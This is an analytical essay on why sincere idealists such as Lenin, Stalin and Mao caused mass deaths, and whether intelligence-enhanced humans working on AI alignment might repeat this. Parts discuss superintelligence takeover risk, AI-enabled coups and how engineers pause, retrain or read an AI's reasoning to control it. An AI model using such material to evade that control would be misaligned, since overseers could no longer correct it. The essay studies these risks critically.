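If a ruler expects his plan to cause 5 million deaths and believes its success would be worth 100 million lives, the expected benefit outweighs the deaths at any chance of success above 5 percent. At one chance in ten, the plan will probably fail, but its expected benefit is still worth 10 million lives. If he believes success is worth a billion lives because the benefit will last for generations, the required chance falls to half a percent. He can lower the threshold as far as he likes by imagining a better future, without any evidence.

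By this arithmetic, a utopian with doubts may be nearly as dangerous as a certain one, because a ruler who would give the order at 95 percent confidence would still give it at 10 percent. Critics of utopians nonetheless usually blame their certainty, as Bertrand Russell did after meeting Lenin.

The calculation also comes out the same way each time he repeats it. After the first 5 million people die, their deaths no longer affect the decision, so he weighs the next 5 million against the same 100 million. Suppose he puts the chance of success at 6 percent a year and the true chance is 1 percent. Five years of this would kill almost 25 million people for about a 5 percent chance of success. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 6 percent chance for a plan that no country has ever carried out.

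There is no record of these leaders making such a calculation, but some of their decisions are consistent with it. Ellman notes that in 1922–23, under Lenin, the Soviet government exported grain to pay for reviving industry while famine was still widespread and an American charity was still sending food. Bernstein quotes the former party secretary of a Chinese commune where 14.5 percent of the members had died. "A few dead is nothing," the man had said, because about 30 percent of the Soviet people had died to build socialism. That figure was far too high, and he should have taken the Soviet famine as a warning rather than a precedent.

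A ruler whose only fault was this moral view would still try to limit deaths. In 1921 Lenin's government let foreigners feed millions of starving people. In 1933 Stalin denied that there was a famine and sought no foreign relief, although imported grain would have saved lives without taking anything from industry. Admitting the famine might have hurt Soviet prestige and credit abroad, but that harm would have been small compared with the loss of millions of lives, so Stalin must have had some other fault.

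### Popper, Berlin and moral limits

One reply is that the arithmetic should compare a ruler's plan with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. Bukharin thought the Soviet Union could industrialise more slowly while leaving peasants on their own farms. Suppose his way had the same chance of success and would have brought 90 million of the 100 million. The violent plan would then gain only an extra 10 million, and would need a 50 percent chance of success to justify 5 million deaths.

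The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reply in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, which redesigns a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which tackles the worst existing evils one at a time. His main argument is that a government that changes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result. It also has to suppress complaints to finish the job, so it loses evidence that the plan is failing. The Great Leap fits this closely, since it introduced communes and changed planting methods, kitchens and the rural workforce within about a year.

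Popper also thought people agree more easily about evils such as hunger than about the ideal society, so a reformer who attacks evils needs less force. He advised working for "the elimination of concrete evils" instead of trying to achieve abstract goods.

The strongest objection to piecemeal reform is that people die while they wait for it. The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India, which had no famine like China's after independence, had nearly four million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. On that estimate, India's slower progress caused as many deaths every eight years as the Great Leap. This is a serious criticism of complacent democracies, but it does not justify the Great Leap, because China's low death rate came mainly from basic health care, schooling and food distribution. Sri Lanka and the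 Indian state of Kerala also achieved low death rates without a famine.

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas who had seen the Russian Revolution as a child, denied that the perfect society idealists promised was possible. In his essay "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he argued that great goods such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, conflict, so no society could have all of them in full. He thought the belief in a final solution to human problems was dangerous because no sacrifice would seem too great to the people who held it.

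Berlin also mocked a favourite phrase of Stalin's defenders, "you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs". *Evil consequences of totalitarian ideologies* quotes it from Walter Duranty's 1932 verse in the *New York Times*. Berlin replied that "the eggs are broken, and the habit of breaking them grows", but nobody ever sees the omelette.

Berlin's argument rules out a perfect society, and with it an unlimited benefit, but not a large, ordinary benefit such as doubling the life expectancy of a poor country. A ruler who promised only that could agree with everything Berlin said about conflicting values and still make the calculation above.

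Other philosophers deny that rulers should decide such questions by adding up harms and benefits. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as a quantity to maximise. On this view, even an accurate forecast of the benefits cannot justify shooting hostages.

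Absolute limits are hard to defend because few people would refuse to kill one innocent person to save a billion. Many philosophers therefore allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe, but not to achieve an improvement. This would exclude most utopian projects, but a determined ruler can describe any project as preventing a catastrophe. The Bolsheviks sincerely thought capitalism would cause another world war, and the Second World War did later break out.

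A rule against killing innocent people would have forbidden the Penza hangings and Yezhov's quotas, whatever anyone believed about socialism. It would have helped less in August 1958, when Mao endorsed the communes without expecting a famine. Popper's advice to try things on a small scale would have been more useful then. Even a ruler who believes that large enough future benefits can justify killing has a practical reason to follow both rules, because the leaders who promised enormous harvests in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia were all wrong. By 1975, Pol Pot could have known about the first two failures.

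### The three features of ideological fanaticism

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors describe a mindset that combines several of these faults. They define it by three features:

- **Absolute certainty** about both facts and morals, usually based on an authority that believers consider infallible. A Khmer Rouge slogan held that the Organisation could not make mistakes.
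- **Manichean tribalism**, named after an ancient religion of light and darkness, which divides people into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them".
- **Willingness to use any means**, including mass violence, because the stakes seem to justify it.

Strong moral conviction is different. Martin Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time, but he listened to evidence, worked with people outside his own group and rejected violence.

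They think fanaticism is most dangerous when all three features are strong. A Nazi without certainty could still change his mind, they argue, and without hatred of an enemy nobody would have a motive for mass harm. The stakes arithmetic is a problem for both claims, because an uncertain ruler may go ahead when the possible gain is so large, and he may accept millions of deaths without hating anyone. When the Great Leap began, its leaders were very certain but felt rather little hatred of the peasants who later starved. Hatred mattered more after Lushan, when the party searched for "right opportunists".

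They leave unintended famines out of their list of atrocities because they mainly want to predict what would happen in a future where powerful people have very advanced technology. They argue that deaths from hunger and accident would then become rare, so the outcome would depend on what the powerful ultimately want. Deliberate killing is better evidence of that than a failed farming policy.

The Great Leap is a hard test of this reasoning because the deaths continued after Mao knew that people were starving. According to Bernstein, Mao was worried in October 1958 about 40,000 deaths from hunger in Yunnan province. He was still worried about hunger the following spring, but from late summer 1959 he essentially forgot about it until the Xinyang report more than a year later. Bernstein gives national death rates of 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 and 25.4 in 1960. If the 1957 rate was normal, there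 were more than nine million extra deaths in 1960 alone, in a population of about 640 million.

Mao did not want these people dead, so it is fair to call their deaths unintended. But the deaths are still evidence of his ultimate values, which include how much he would give up to keep people alive as well as his goals. He would not give up the Leap, or even let Peng Dehuai criticise it. Better technology might have spared him the choice between steel and food, but it would not have made him value the peasants' lives more, and a ruler with more power would probably have attempted something larger.

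Althaus and his co-authors count the Ukrainian famine but not the Chinese one, because they think Stalin was trying to crush Ukrainian independence movements. Without that disputed motive, the two famines look much more alike, since in each the leader knew that people were starving and intensified the campaign that was starving them.

### Were Stalin and Mao simply malevolent?

Perhaps neither man meant well, in which case we don't have to explain how a sincere idealist could commit atrocities. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) makes the best case for this view. It describes four malevolent traits that tend to occur together. Machiavellian people manipulate others to get power, narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration, psychopaths are callous and feel little guilt, and sadists enjoy causing pain.

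The evidence on Stalin is strong. He repeatedly turned against friends, gave detailed instructions for torture and let an enormous personality cult grow around him. The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from the biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many historians of China consider unreliable. Mao's vanity is easier to establish. At Lushan he answered a private letter about steel and grain by threatening to raise a new army, which fits the pattern for grandiose rulers in the table above.

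Althaus and Baumann caution that it is hard to judge the personalities of dead people, and that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also list autocrats with more benevolent traits, including Gorbachev and Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Atatürk is a doubtful choice, since his army killed at least 13,000 people while suppressing the Kurds of Dersim in 1937–38.

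Their list of malevolent dictators also suggests that malevolence alone is not enough to cause killing on the largest scale. It includes Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled Romania for 24 years without killing on anything like Stalin's scale, and François Duvalier of Haiti, whose victims numbered in the tens of thousands. Both were brutal and vain, but neither tried to remake the countryside in a few years however many people died. Population does not explain the difference, since Romania had more than twice as many people as Cambodia.

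Malevolence and sincerity can also occur in the same person. *What is malevolence* notes that people with dark traits can have moral convictions, and *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* allows that malevolence and fanaticism may not be clearly separable. Stalin's private papers show that he believed in communism, and his treatment of his friends shows that he was cruel. His cruelty helps explain the torture and the shootings, but it does much less to explain why he wanted collective farms, or why young people like Lev Kopelev, who pitied the peasants, took their last food for him.

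### Who would be a clean case?

A clear case of a benevolent killer would be a ruler who was kind in private, took no pleasure in suffering, wanted to hear the truth, and still caused hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot each fail at least one of these conditions.

Lenin comes closer. Althaus and Baumann do not name him among their malevolent dictators. He lived modestly, disliked flattery and changed course in 1921 when his grain policy failed. But *Evil consequences of totalitarian ideologies* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who notes that in 1908 Lenin blamed the fall of the Paris Commune on the workers' "excessive generosity" to enemies they should have exterminated. In March 1922 he wrote to the Politburo that the famine, when people were eating human flesh, was the ideal moment to seize the church's valuables, and that the more of the reactionary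 clergy they shot, the better. A kind man might have ordered the seizure to buy food, but he would not have hoped for more executions.

Dzerzhinsky is probably the best case among those who gave the orders. He took nothing for himself, and in 1921, while still running the Cheka, he took charge of a commission to help the millions of children left homeless by war and famine. By Ryan's average, the Cheka executed nearly 120,000 people under him. But he was carrying out Lenin's policy, and had said openly that it would kill some innocent people.

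Among leaders whose policies killed millions, Liu Shaoqi comes closest to a case of mistaken belief. He promoted the Great Leap enthusiastically in 1958. When he went back to his home village in 1961 and saw what had happened, he apologised to the peasants, and he then pressed the party to retreat. Someone who had been mistaken about farming would behave this way. But in 1959, when Peng Dehuai tried to tell the party much the same thing, Liu had joined in condemning him.

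## Would enhanced humans with good intentions do the same?

Liu Shaoqi turned against the Great Leap Forward after he saw what it had done to his home village. If he had foreseen the famine in 1958, he might have spoken up before it began. Some researchers hope that much more intelligent people would have this kind of foresight, and want to apply it to a problem they think is beyond anyone alive today.

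### The case for smarter researchers

AI alignment is the problem of building an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans that still acts for their good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, thinks that people could solve it in principle but are nowhere near doing so. MIRI argues for raising human intelligence in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares.

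MIRI compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who could not tell an exciting theory from real knowledge of how to make gold. Scientists often make this mistake, and experiments eventually correct them. But MIRI expects the first badly designed superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the failure. It therefore wants researchers who can tell whether they have found a solution. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few faint clues, and MIRI hopes people a step or two beyond him would notice their own rationalisations and stop being overconfident.

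It says these people would come "pre-aligned", because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. It admits that people can reasonably worry about a power grab by a group building a superintelligence. It thinks the danger is manageable on three conditions:

- The candidates are visibly altruistic and charitable from the start.
- Their intelligence increases only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

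MIRI presents enhancement as one option among several. It also insists that governments must first stop development of the most advanced AI, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race.

The most likely method of enhancement is to select or edit the genes of embryos. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the idea, calls enhancement "strong" if it adds about 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius. Companies already screen embryos for disease risks, but nobody has produced a strongly enhanced person. A comment under his essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong enhancement technically possible within five to ten years, and the children would then have to grow up. (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk, here the risk that AI kills everyone.)

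### Are people easier to align than machines?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in November 2025 that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He pointed out that people naturally want power, status and pleasure, that clever sociopaths can hide their plans for years, and that power tends to make people worse.

Millidge mainly argues that AIs would be easier to control than enhanced humans. Engineers can copy an AI, pause it, restore an earlier version, choose what it learns from and retrain it when it misbehaves. They can also read some of its reasoning. Parents and teachers can do very little of this with a child, and every child is different. Each experiment to learn which genes make people kind would take about twenty years. The only advantage he sees in enhancement is that it would happen later, which leaves more time to prepare.

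*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies directly to Millidge. It mainly argues that similar beings tend to have similar values, so a somewhat altered human who grows up in a somewhat altered society should still have fairly good ones. Enhanced people would also need the same air and food as everyone else and benefit from many of the same laws. They would grow up in different families and countries, so no single company would control them. Brain size and the limited number of helpful genes would restrict enhancement, at least for a while.

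Millidge is right that an AI is easier to control. The reply is right that a human is a better starting point, but that is a weak guarantee against atrocity, because Lenin and Dzerzhinsky also had human brains and grew up in human families. The reply describes a scenario in which enhanced people found their own state and kill everyone outside it. It calls this very bad, but says the future would still be human, which it counts in favour of the human path. Someone can therefore accept the reply's whole argument and still expect enhanced people to commit atrocities.

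The control that Millidge finds missing would also be dangerous. Stalin and Pol Pot tried to find out what their colleagues secretly thought, and killed many of them because they could not. Millidge recognizes the difficulty and asks whether, if a tenth of the enhanced people turned out to be sociopaths plotting to take over, everyone else should execute them, imprison them for life or re-educate them.

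### Enhancement for everyone

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen begins with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably help. He notes that this is not really a proof. In part 2, he gives the reply that the present level has an advantage because laws and customs have adapted to people of roughly today's abilities, and may fail to restrain much cleverer ones.

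He also argues that intelligence makes self-deception harder. People easily fool themselves about distant or abstract dangers, but rarely about immediate ones, such as falling off a roof. Someone who understands a subject well can see a distant danger almost as vividly as an immediate one. Such understanding might have helped in 1958, when the famine was still a forecast, but it would have helped less after Lushan, when Mao already had reports of hunger.

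Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, whereas MIRI would choose altruistic candidates. He thinks that limiting enhancement to good people is largely unworkable, and that denying it to everyone else would cause justified conflict. Open access makes his own position harder to defend, since he cannot assume that the extra intelligence would go only to people with good aims. But he thinks that if only a minority had the technology, ruthless people might capture it, or the minority might become ruthless. If everyone had it, the majority would also become better at restraining ruthless people.

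Part 2 is his deliberate search for reasons why enhancement might do harm, and he does not believe all of them. Several would apply to well-meaning people:

- The first enhanced people might form a close community, share the same mistakes and stop checking each other.
- They might be so used to being the cleverest people present that they trusted their own judgement about when to break moral rules.
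- The first parents to use the technology might be unusually reckless, or want to enlist their children in a cause.
- Enhancement might raise IQ without raising wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without an adult's self-control.

The Bolsheviks had the first two faults without any enhancement. They banned factions within their own party and thought their theory entitled them to shoot hostages. Benson-Tilsen answers the last point by arguing that judgement and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, so more intelligence should improve them.

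A comment under part 2 offers some evidence against this. The commenter estimates that about 5 to 7 million people have an IQ above 145 (revised down from 11 million). Almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, which suggests that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. But this is evidence of bad judgement only if the danger is as great as the commenter thinks, and some of those people may have considered the question and disagreed.

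### What a person would want after knowing more

A person's extrapolated values are what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea and proposes it as a goal for a superintelligent machine. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a more important sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

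Yudkowsky then extends this to all of humanity, with four changes:

1. **Knew more.** People's choices no longer rest on false beliefs, as Fred's choice of box A did.
2. **Thought faster.** They have had time to find better solutions, and may also be more intelligent.
3. **Were more the people we wished we were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. If Fred also sincerely wishes to be free of hatred, his extrapolated values would not include the murder.
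4. **Had grown up farther together.** People have influenced one another, since nobody develops values alone in a padded cell.

The machine should act only where the results agree. It should also respect people's wishes about which of their desires to extrapolate and how to interpret the result.

This uncomfortably resembles Lenin's vanguard party, which also claimed to act on what the workers would want if they understood their situation. Yudkowsky saw the danger. He thinks people are bad at working out what others would want and have a strong tendency to interfere in their lives "for their own good". He says that humans acting for one another should not go beyond conclusions the other person would readily accept once someone explained them. If that person hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Under this rule, the party could not have claimed to act for the Kronstadt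 sailors.

### Which faults reflection would cure

False beliefs about the world are the easiest to correct, as Mao showed when he called off his campaign against sparrows. Some of the political beliefs behind the killing were also claims about the world. Stalin thought that private farming would eventually bring down a communist party, but the Chinese party has ruled a country of family farms since the early 1980s. Yudkowsky similarly thinks it would be foolish to program an AI to bring about communism, because communism is a means to other ends, and the AI could not abandon it if it failed.

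However much enhanced humans knew, they could still believe that future benefits outweigh present lives. Better forecasts would only help them rule out plans that could not work. This view is especially dangerous when applied to AI because the stakes are so large. Yudkowsky writes of a possible future with trillions of lives or more. With a trillion lives at stake, the view would justify 5 million deaths for a one in 200,000 chance of success. Yudkowsky does not reason this way. He says that the people alive now matter partly because they should help decide what that future will be.

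Doctrines that forbid doubt are harder still. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses even to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B, but who would be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled". A machine could still work out what Fred would think if he looked in both boxes, without persuading him to look. Enhanced people would have to look for themselves, and a believer who thought doubt was treason could use his extra intelligence to defend the doctrine.

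In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus worries more about malevolence and fanaticism than about bias, confusion or ordinary selfishness, because people who endorse their cruelty or fanatical beliefs will resist changing them. Some people with sadistic urges would get rid of them if they could, but others regard empathy as a weakness.

Yudkowsky's third change, becoming more the person one wishes to be, could even make a believer worse. It works for Fred because Fred wishes he did not hate. Lev Kopelev, a young activist who helped take food from Ukrainian peasants, wished in 1933 that he did not feel pity. Getting that wish would have made him more efficient at taking food. Decades later, after learning more, he was ashamed of having suppressed his pity. The result depends on whether a person learns more before he becomes who he wishes to be,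 and a leader who controlled his own enhancement could choose the wrong order.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) reports a survey of 1,084 people in several countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent of respondents agreed that humans should create hell if it did not exist, chose "forever" as the time that evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers. People answer such questions quickly and without consequences, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would want after long thought. But the figures are too high to dismiss everyone who gave these answers as a sadist.

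In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether thoughtful people would end up agreeing. He calls the idea that most humans would converge on similar values a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. A false belief about the physical world eventually leads to a failed prediction, but nothing similar corrects a person's values. People who agree about everyday cases may want very different things when they have great power. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants only to prevent suffering would both feed a hungry child, but with complete control of the universe, the first might fill it with bliss and the second might end all life in it.

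Carlsmith still thinks that many humans would do far better with such power than a machine indifferent to human life. The few real examples of long reflection are mixed. Kopelev and Gunnar Bergström changed their minds about the governments they had supported. Pol Pot told Nate Thayer, eighteen years after losing power, that his conscience was clear.

### Distrusting one's own good reasons

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests a safeguard that does not depend on having the right values. He describes revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they replace, and then become corrupt themselves without planning to. In his account, humans may have evolved to seek power for what feel like unselfish reasons and then use it for their own benefit, because ancestors who did so had more descendants.

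He concludes that people should distrust the feeling that a harmful act is best for everyone, and should keep to moral rules even when breaking one seems justified. Someone who thinks seizing power would help the tribe should remember that humans are likely to think so whether or not it is true. He accepts that a different kind of mind, without these defects, might rightly kill one person to save five, but he does not claim that he may do so himself.

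The evolutionary explanation is speculative, and it fits Dzerzhinsky poorly because he took nothing for himself. But the broken promises of abundance in Russia, China and Cambodia support the rule even without that explanation.

MIRI expects enhanced people to be kind because they would have ordinary human brains, but by Yudkowsky's argument, power could corrupt those brains too. Greater intelligence might help them notice the problem, or only help them find better excuses.

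### Is this a distinct kind of failure?

People who mean well and still cause atrocities may all be either cruel or ignorant. If so, an enhancement project could protect itself by rejecting cruel candidates and informing the rest. There are three ways to test this.

Screening for malice would probably miss idealists who are willing to commit atrocities. Suppose that among 1,000 candidates for enhancement, ten are cruel, and another ten are kind but would sacrifice millions of people for a good enough cause. A test for cruelty that is 95 percent accurate would probably catch nine or ten of the cruel candidates, but at most one of the kind ones who would sacrifice millions. MIRI's requirement of visible altruism would do no better. Dzerzhinsky was visibly self-sacrificing for twenty years before he had any power, and he would have been an excellent candidate.

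The second test is whether the fault would remain if people knew more. Only part of it would, because knowledge corrects mistakes about farming but not the view that a party may shoot hostages for the sake of socialism.

The third is whether the failure needs a different remedy. Elections, courts and a free press restrain sincere rulers as well as cruel ones. But the best protection against cruel people is to keep them out of power, and this does not work for people whose convictions make them dangerous. A project would have to ask candidates what they would do to others for a good cause, and whether they have ever given up a belief that mattered to them. It would also need strict rules about methods, and outsiders who could stop the work.

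Sincere idealism therefore clearly passes the first test and partly passes the other two. It is distinct enough from other faults that a project choosing only kind, well-informed people would still be at risk. It is not entirely separate from them, though, since most of the historical leaders had more than one fault.

### How enhanced people would differ from these rulers

The most important difference is that enhanced people would not control a state. The Bolsheviks had a government within a day of taking power and a political police force within weeks, while enhanced people would start as children and then become students and researchers. Under open access they would be spread across many countries and could not easily act together. MIRI's plan is riskier in this respect, because the researchers would be designing something more powerful than any government and would gain that power if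 they succeeded.

Enhanced humans should also be better at forecasting. A better planner than Pol Pot would have tested the three-ton rice target on a few farms first. But the Khmer Rouge leaders made this mistake despite their education, and one of them had written a doctoral thesis on Cambodia's economy. Forecasters improve by finding out when they are wrong. MIRI expects that nobody could safely do this with a superintelligence, so enhanced researchers would have to be right without that feedback, which is when people usually forecast worst.

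A third difference is that parents or institutions would choose enhanced people, whereas civil war favoured rulers who were willing to kill. But enhanced people who grew up under persecution, or during a race against a hostile country, might become just as ruthless. Benson-Tilsen thinks persecution could make enhanced people antisocial or reckless, and that governments might speed up AI research because they fear a rival's enhanced citizens.

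The danger is greater with enhanced leaders because ordinary people might be unable to tell when leaders much more intelligent than themselves were mistaken or lying. Kautsky and Luxemburg could see what was wrong with the Bolsheviks' arguments because they were as clever as Lenin and had read the same books. Benson-Tilsen raises this problem too, and adds that society might trust enhanced people too much. A long record of correct predictions would give everyone a good reason to stop checking their claims.

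### Good rulers or limited power

The proposals differ on whether to ensure that powerful people are good or that nobody has too much power. MIRI relies on both, since it wants altruistic researchers inside a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen relies mainly on spreading ability widely, and would leave it to everyone else to restrain bad people.

The best argument for concentrating on goodness is that dispersed power can fail very badly. If any one of a thousand capable groups built an AI that killed everyone, the other 999 could not undo it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that open access would give more people this ability, and that small groups working on new ideas would be hard to regulate. Carlsmith adds that many competing powers are little comfort if none of them cares about you. He thinks goodness needs at least enough strength to protect itself.

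It is hard to decide whom to trust as a ruler. Carlsmith reasons that if small differences in values would ruin the future, then nobody else is safe with complete power, and neither is the person you will be after reading a book that changes your mind. One reader comes close to this position in a comment on the reply to Millidge, saying they would happily hand the future to about ten enhanced clones of themselves.

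Carlsmith answers by treating alignment partly as a question about the balance of power. People already live alongside others whose values they would not want imposed on the universe, and laws, rights and rival powers make this bearable. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who want to spend their money on making paperclips. Most liberals would find this odd but leave them alone, as they would stamp collectors. Someone who wanted to rearrange these people's lives to make the world better would have what he calls "meddling preferences". A utopian project is an extreme case, because the people behind it claim the right to remake everyone else's life.

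Carlsmith allows exceptions for serious harm, such as torture or child abuse, and a determined utopian could try to use them by defining harm broadly. The Bolsheviks, for example, described private property as violence against workers. Still, a rule that permits interference only to stop one person harming another leaves less room for this than one that permits it whenever the result would be better.

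Yudkowsky tried in 2004 to combine the two approaches. A single superintelligence would have enormous power, but it would act on the extrapolated wishes of all humanity, so its programmers would have no larger vote than anyone else. He tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build such a machine and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew with the same task. They cannot tell him to follow the Koran, because he would refuse. The best they can do is ask him to include everyone and allow for the possibility that he is badly wrong. Yudkowsky decided to follow the same advice.

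A utopian who honestly went through this exercise would find it hard to defend a vanguard party. But the plan has weaknesses. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might block a mild, confused one held by 60 percent, which could let fanatics block what most people want. He soon had doubts about these rules and treated them as provisional. He also admitted that the programmers would still have to choose how the machine extrapolated people's wishes, and that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. A believer who controlled the extrapolation could do great harm while sincerely claiming to serve everyone.

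Althaus and his co-authors put more weight on keeping power out of the wrong hands. They recommend protecting liberal democracies, preventing coups that use AI, and securing the most capable AI systems against theft. They also want developers to give AI systems a wise and benevolent character rather than rely on limits alone.

Limits on enhanced humans' power look like a safer protection than a test for good character, because they can work even if the test fails and are easier to check than a person's motives. Concentrating on character makes more sense if a single mistake could kill everyone, but then it is even more important that someone can stop the project. MIRI's institution would have to provide this protection, and MIRI does not say who could dismiss the enhanced researchers or halt their work.
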